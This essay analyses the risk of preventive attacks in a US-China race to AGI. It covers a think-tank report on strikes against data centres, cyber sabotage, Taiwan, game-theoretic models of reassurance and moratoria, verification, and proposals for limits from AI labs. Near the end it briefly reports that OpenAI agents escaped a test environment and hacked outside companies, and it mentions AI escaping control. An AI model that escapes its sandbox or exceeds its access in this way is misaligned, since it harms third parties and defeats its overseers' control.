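1. It could raise economic growth and the capacity to produce goods, which would presumably include weapons.
2. It could give one country much more influence over the information that people around the world see.
3. It could provide new military capabilities.
4. It could be misaligned or escape control on a large scale.
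5. It could have political effects further downstream. Stokes wants programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, to keep countries from losing their cohesion.

The last two mechanisms can weaken the country that wins the race to AGI. For example, its AGI could put millions of people out of work, and the government could lose their support.

Even the first three would not work automatically. Stokes argues that a state would have to use its AGI for specific, valuable tasks and do them more cheaply than it could by other means. This might not always be possible. A better missile designed by an AGI adds nothing to a country's power until factories build it, and the design may never matter if an older missile does the job at a tenth of the price. Fearon similarly argues that ideas are slow to become equipment.

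Stokes then divides the future into four phases. At first both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is on the cusp of it, then only one has it, and finally both have it. The phases could blur if AGI does not arrive at a single moment that others can observe. A preventive attack would come in the second phase, but a president who thought China was on the cusp might order a strike after Chinese engineers had already finished the model and stored copies elsewhere.

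Two of the nine recommendations deal with a Chinese lead. One is that the United States hold a "scenario exercise to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The other is that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Another recommendation is to open diplomatic channels with China on AI, but Chinese officials might doubt that the offer was sincere if the United States was also rehearsing an intervention against them.

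According to press coverage, the report also discusses diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic means of intervention, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before China has finished developing it. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* (Developpez.com) quotes Stokes's warning that such strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or hacking, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". China is currently the laggard, so Beijing could apply the same reasoning to American laboratories.

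Stokes's argument about converting AGI into power weakens the case for bombing. If a rival needs years to do this, Washington could use those years to copy the technology or build its own. A strike would be easier to justify if AGI quickly gave China power without new factories, as it might through hacking, or if Washington feared that China would lose control of it.

### How an exercise became a bombing plan

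At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Stokes also wanted policymakers to learn how AGI works and reason from the science to the policy, as they had once done with nuclear weapons. Setting a standard of evidence in advance is sensible because it makes analysts less likely to talk themselves into an attack during a crisis, but officials could come to treat meeting that standard as an automatic trigger.

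Some headlines left the false impression that Stokes had told the government to carry out bombings. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), republished from the South China Morning Post, kept the important word "consider". Collins (2026), published six days later, omitted it in the title *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Wilkins wrote that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, but the report expressly makes no judgement about whether AGI will emerge. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, classified the proposal as a hazard.

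William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that a strike would risk war between two nuclear powers, and said it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres over what they might do in the future. The Shanghai news site Guancha put the charge of recklessness in the headline of its article, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (Guancha, 2026). Guancha accused American politicians and think tanks of militarising technology and insisted that technological competition is no reason to declare war. It also noted that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, a distinction that several English headlines failed to make.

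Americans had discussed preventive attacks on AI projects well before this. In December 2025, a CNAS commentary (2025) described a debate with proposals ranging from a Manhattan Project for AGI to military preemption to stop anyone from building it. It recommended humility, since nobody knows whether AGI is possible. Then, in September 2026, a former White House official asked the government to start preparing, and Chinese readers heard about it the next day.

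It is unclear how much public support an attack would have. The best-known survey of AI researchers, which questioned 2,778 of them in 2023, covered when AI would outperform people and what might follow, but not whether a state should use force to prevent it. The closest comparison is with nuclear weapons. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Americans whether they would support striking a country that was developing a nuclear bomb. Support was about 11 percentage points lower if the country was a democracy. This suggests that voters would more readily support striking China than a democratic ally, but respondents were imagining a country that, unlike China, could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

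### Hacking and theft

The two governments already attack each other's networks, and each accuses the other of starting it. In February 2024, American agencies said that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. The intruders took little information of value, and the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to cause disruption in a crisis. China denies this and has called the group an American invention. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps the country's official time, on which banks, power companies and the armed forces depend.

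Both operations could affect AI, though neither was aimed at it. Data centres need electricity, and the thousands of chips in a training run need accurate clocks.

The known operations against AI companies were mostly thefts meant to help the thief catch up, which doesn't slow anyone down. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese firms. American accusations of distillation also concern copying, as did the hearing where Chan testified, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

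An attack on DeepSeek is the nearest thing to a public case of disruption. In January 2025, as its R1 model was becoming famous, DeepSeek restricted new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. Chinese state media said the internet addresses involved were in the United States. But hackers anywhere can route traffic through American computers, and nobody has shown that a government was responsible. The attack inconvenienced users for some days and had no obvious effect on DeepSeek's research.

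Fear of sabotage is much more common than known sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a national project built with parts from existing supply chains could contain Chinese trojan horses, hidden features that would let an enemy spy on a data centre or damage it. China's complaint about the H20 reflected the same fear about American technology. Even if the trojan horses don't exist, the fear gives each government a reason to build its own supply chain, which would leave each with less to lose from a break with the other.

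No publicly known cyber operation by either government was clearly designed to slow the other's AI development, though some sabotage may have gone unnoticed. The public record shows that both governments break into each other's networks to spy and to prepare for war, and that they use trade law when they openly try to slow each other's AI.

### Taiwan

China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, and it has never renounced the use of force. AI has given both China and the United States more reasons to care about the island. American AI depends on Taiwan's chip factories, so a blockade would be China's most effective way to slow it without attacking the United States.

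If American compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, a blockade of Taiwan that stopped all new chips for that year would deprive the United States of compute equal to roughly one and a half times its present stock. An attack on existing data centres could destroy at most the present stock. In practice the loss from a blockade would be smaller, because TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona. China would lose chips too, since the Nvidia chips it buys or smuggles also come from Taiwan.

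The new chip factories in Arizona could make the next few years more dangerous. A blockade of Taiwan is Beijing's best means of slowing American AI, but it will do less harm as the factories expand. A Chinese leader who expected to need a blockade might therefore be tempted to impose one early. American officials might also become less willing to fight for Taiwan if they no longer needed its chips. If Beijing sensed that, it could conclude either that it was safe to wait or that it could attack at little risk. In 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said that Xi had told the army to be ready to invade by 2027, the year in which some forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher. Burns added that being ready did not mean that Xi had decided to invade.

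A crisis that began over Taiwan could spread to AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a secret meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions into American infrastructure to Washington's support for Taiwan. American officials took this as a warning. If China used its access to black out part of Virginia during a blockade of Taiwan, it might be trying to delay American troops, but data centres would lose power too. An American president who already feared losing the AI race could see the blackout as the start of an attack on American AI and respond by attacking Chinese data centres.

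If American hackers sabotaged a Chinese training run, Beijing would have few data centres within easy reach to attack in return, but it could put pressure on Taiwan within days. Chinese ships and aircraft already exercise around the island, so another exercise would not at first look like retaliation.

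## Proposals to lower the risk without threatening attack

Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways a country can avert an attack by a rival that fears its AI projects into three groups. The country can protect its projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten retaliation so that the rival would lose more than it gained, or offer reassurance and rewards so that the rival sees less need to attack.

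In the earlier example, a government that gave an attack a 30% chance of success expected it to avert 7.5% of the loss it feared. The attack would be worthwhile if the government's expected losses from attacking were, say, 5% of that feared loss. It would no longer be worthwhile if its chance of success were halved, the expected losses from attacking doubled, or the government thought the rival half as likely to exploit its lead.

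Retaliation is the least reliable of the three. A country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. Retaliation in kind would not deter such a country, and a threat to retaliate more harshly is hard to believe when the attack is small. An attacker who expects to stay hidden can ignore both threats. Better tools for tracing attacks would help, and Mueller sees no drawback to them.

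### Surviving an attack

Mazarr would replace the threats of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with a "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Because neither country would trust a promise alone, Washington would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. The most important part is resilience, which includes dispersing and defending data centres, improving cybersecurity and practising how to run essential services when systems fail.

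The AGI Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller has a similar aim. The United States would protect the AI industry and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. These countermeasures would make it less frightening to be second for a while. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) goes further and treats resilience as a core element of a competitive AI strategy.

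Some of these measures would be cheap. A developer can store copies of its models in several places, and a government can plan in advance which data centres would take over the work of a damaged one. Other measures would slow research or raise its cost, and Mueller expects private companies to resist them unless they see the need. A partial defence may also achieve little, because the attacker can target whatever remains exposed. Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, hackers have little reason to stop when they can try again every night with little expense or risk.

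Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, through "a thousand incremental steps", so no single moment lets one country dominate. If AI research suddenly sped up tenfold, a trailing government would still fear domination, however well it had protected its data centres. Mazarr answers that resilience should preserve the ability to retaliate by many means, so that even a country with far better AI could not expect to get away with an attack. This would work if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI.

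### Whether protection shields a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, because a developer that nobody can sabotage is free to race. Under MAIM's assumptions, they are right. In the earlier example, where giving in was worth 30, an 80% chance of successful sabotage makes racing to superintelligence worth only 19, so the leader holds back. If better protection cuts that chance to 40%, racing is worth 59 and the leader goes ahead.

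Mueller replies that most protective measures add little offensive power, so they should not alarm a rival as new missiles would. This is true of a hospital's backup generator. But if the rival fears the AI inside a data centre as a weapon, protecting the data centre also protects that AI.

Protecting data centres can also encourage a rival to attack before the work is finished. If an attack has a 30% chance of success today but will have only a 10% chance once the leader has moved its chips underground, an undecided rival has a reason to attack now. An underground data centre would take at least four and a half years to build, so the rival would have plenty of time to realise that its chances will fall. Storing copies of a model elsewhere takes days, so it does not give the rival time to attack first.

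The objection applies mainly to protecting frontier laboratories. Protecting power grids, banks and nuclear command systems does not help a developer get ahead of its rivals. It also limits the harm that a rival's superintelligence could do, which reduces the fear that leads to preventive attacks. Governments that want resilience without provoking each other should therefore start with these systems.

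### Promises that cost something to break

Reassurance has to overcome the commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage.

One model of the problem is a game between a leading state and a trailing one. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the trailing state cannot tell which. The leader sends a signal, such as a promise, and the trailing state then chooses whether to attack. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

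Suppose that war has a payoff of −20 for each side and peace a payoff of 0. Being dominated has a payoff of −100 for the trailing state, while dominating has a payoff of 60 for an aggressive leader and 0 for a restrained one. If the leader only promises not to dominate, the trailing state learns nothing, because an aggressive leader would make the same promise. The trailing state will then wait rather than attack only if it already thinks the chance that the leader is aggressive is below 20% (20/100).

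Making a sacrifice in advance does not show that a leader is restrained. A restrained leader would give up as much as 20 to avoid a war in which it would lose 20. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 80, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 60 later. An aggressive leader would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would. Spreading the sacrifice over many years makes no difference, as long as the leader has to make it however it behaves.

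A penalty can work if it applies only when the leader breaks its promise not to dominate. If the penalty is more than 60, even an aggressive leader gains nothing by dominating, so the trailing state can safely wait without knowing which kind of leader it faces. The leader could instead hand over a deposit worth more than 60 and get it back only if it keeps the promise.

A state may get a new leader, or power may change the one it has. Patell and Guest calculate that the trailing state will attack if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive exceeds a threshold, which is 20% with these numbers. They think this risk could undo even a solution based on penalties. In their own model, however, a penalty above 60 would also bind the new leader. A change of leader is dangerous only if the penalty was already too small or the new leader values domination more than the old one did.

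Some of the proposals need no new technology. The president could make public commitments, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. The Pentagon could stop applying its strictest secrecy rules, which withhold information from most of Congress, to weapons that AI helped design. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike. A 2014 bill would have required consultation for combat operations lasting more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might be over much sooner.

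Other proposals are more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promises. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or systems that automatically shut down military data centres if they detect an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a roughly similar automatic penalty, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

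A country that could dominate the world might not care about losing some chips, and might be able to take them back by force. Patell and Guest accept that full reassurance may be impossible if the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. But a real government would have doubts. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it, and a 70% chance that Washington would then use it against China. The overall risk is 29%, above the 20% threshold. If modest measures lower the last estimate to 40%, the overall risk falls below the threshold, to 17%, so Beijing waits.

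Restraint in this sense rules out only threats to a country's survival. Beijing could believe every American promise and still expect to lose every dispute over trade or Taiwan. It could also fear that American developers would lose control of their AI, in which case promises about how the United States would use it would offer no protection.

### When both states would gain from a pause

A moratorium on superintelligence would directly address the fear of losing control. Critics say that it is against each state's interests, because a state that stops will lose to one that doesn't. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to show that whether a moratorium is against the states' interests depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

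Two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while pausing is slower but completely safe. Winning safely is worth 1. In the harshest version, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state. A state that races while the other pauses is more likely to win. The table shows how large *C* has to be before each state prefers to pause, using the paper's formulas for three sizes of lead. The lead is measured by the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

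| | Leader wins 50% | Leader wins 73% | Leader wins 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the other pauses | 1.6 | 0.4 | Any value |
| Trailing state pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Leader pauses even if the other races | 8.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Trailing state pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 13.4 | 16.4 |

If *C* is 10, both states pause regardless of the lead. If *C* is 2, the result depends on the lead. Two equal states will both pause if they trust each other and both race if they don't. If one has a moderate lead, both race. If one has a large lead, it pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the trailing state races because racing is its only real chance of winning.

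Roussel and colleagues write that racing dominates when the two states are nearly equal. Their formulas suggest that equal states also need the least fear of catastrophe to agree to a mutual pause, as long as each trusts the other. The trailing state is usually harder to persuade. Today that is China, so a moratorium may depend more on Beijing's fear of uncontrolled AI than on Washington's.

Making defeat less terrible would help. If the loser kept 30% of the prize, the trailing state's threshold in the middle column would fall from 2.8 to 1.7. If the 15% risk were 5% instead, and racing brought a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, the threshold for equal states would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

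The model is a seriously incomplete guide to preventing war because its states cannot attack each other and, even when both pause, one of them eventually wins. Such a pause reduces the fear of uncontrolled AI but not the fear of domination. To remove both, an agreement would have to last until the two governments had settled how to share the benefits and the power. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing polls, expert statements and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But a president may not share the public's fear, and Trump was calling the danger a "hoax" as recently as September.

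### Checking that the other side has stopped

Each government would want proof that the other had paused. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in training. Inspectors would track AI chips and verify how the chips were being used. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide.

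Patell and Guest explain that verification requires inspectors to show both that the known AI systems obey the rules and that no secret ones exist. The first is hard because developers want to protect their methods and anyone who holds a model's weights can easily retrain it after the inspectors leave. The second is even harder because a secret project can use smuggled chips and ordinary-looking buildings.

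Devices built into chips could do some of the inspectors' work by blocking forbidden training. Engineers may need several years to develop them, and existing chips would not have them. If total computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, these older chips would make up only 16% of it two years after all new chips start including the device. But they would still provide as much computing power as the whole world had at the start of those two years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the old chips could do nine times as much by then. A fixed cap on computation would therefore become easier to evade over time, so the proposed agreement also restricts research.

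Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that any inspection of AI itself can work. Inspectors could visit nuclear power plants without learning much about a country's other weapons. But AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose commercial and military secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe would regulate how armies use AI but not how it is developed. They take rockets as their model. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but by the 1970s they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos and the launchers in the open, so observers could tell them apart. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could make military AI similarly recognisable by requiring special chips, separate networks or digital watermarks. Outsiders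 would have to follow the rules to buy the cartel's technology.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms took part in the treaty against chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. But a watermark identifies only the systems of those who choose to apply it. A general-purpose model can also plan a cyberattack without belonging to an army. Vaynman and Volpe say their cartel can work only if cheating brings no more than a small, brief advantage and the first country to reach AGI cannot eliminate its rivals. Under those conditions, countries already have the least reason to launch a preventive attack. The cartel could still prevent some false alarms by making it clearer which systems are weapons.

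### Limits proposed by the companies

AI companies have started to ask for limits. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The next month OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Fortune (2026) then reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer",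 according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The most specific proposal came on 30 November, when OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that frontier labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before each step. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company suggests perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next.

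Perplexity would be an imperfect measure of a model's capability. Developers can make a model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on a problem, and neither changes how well it predicts text. A lab could therefore stay within the limit while its systems became much more powerful.

An agreement among American labs to hold back would have mixed effects on the risk of war. If they held back for six months, much of their lead over China could disappear. That would give Beijing less reason to fear American domination and Washington more reason to fear being overtaken. OpenAI notes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, so governments may not let their companies stop. The labs' promise also would not reassure Beijing much unless Chinese inspectors or a trusted third party could check their unreleased models. But if the labs agreed on a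 workable measure, governments would have something to write into a treaty, which they lack today.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety. China's commerce ministry said the first discussion took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States (quoted in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Former officials say such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

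Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun.

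The announced terms do not include inspections, limits on AI development or a promise not to sabotage the other country's projects. The talks grew out of trade negotiations, so the military and intelligence officials who would plan or detect sabotage may not be taking part. A government that had secretly attacked its rival could lie when the rival called.

The incident channel could also be useful when nobody has attacked. If the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing could easily have blamed the US government. With a working channel, Washington could have sent the agents' logs within hours, which would have been far more convincing than a denial. The earlier example gave a 70% chance of at least one false alarm within five years. If the channel cleared up half of these alarms in time, the chance of at least one going unresolved would be 45%.
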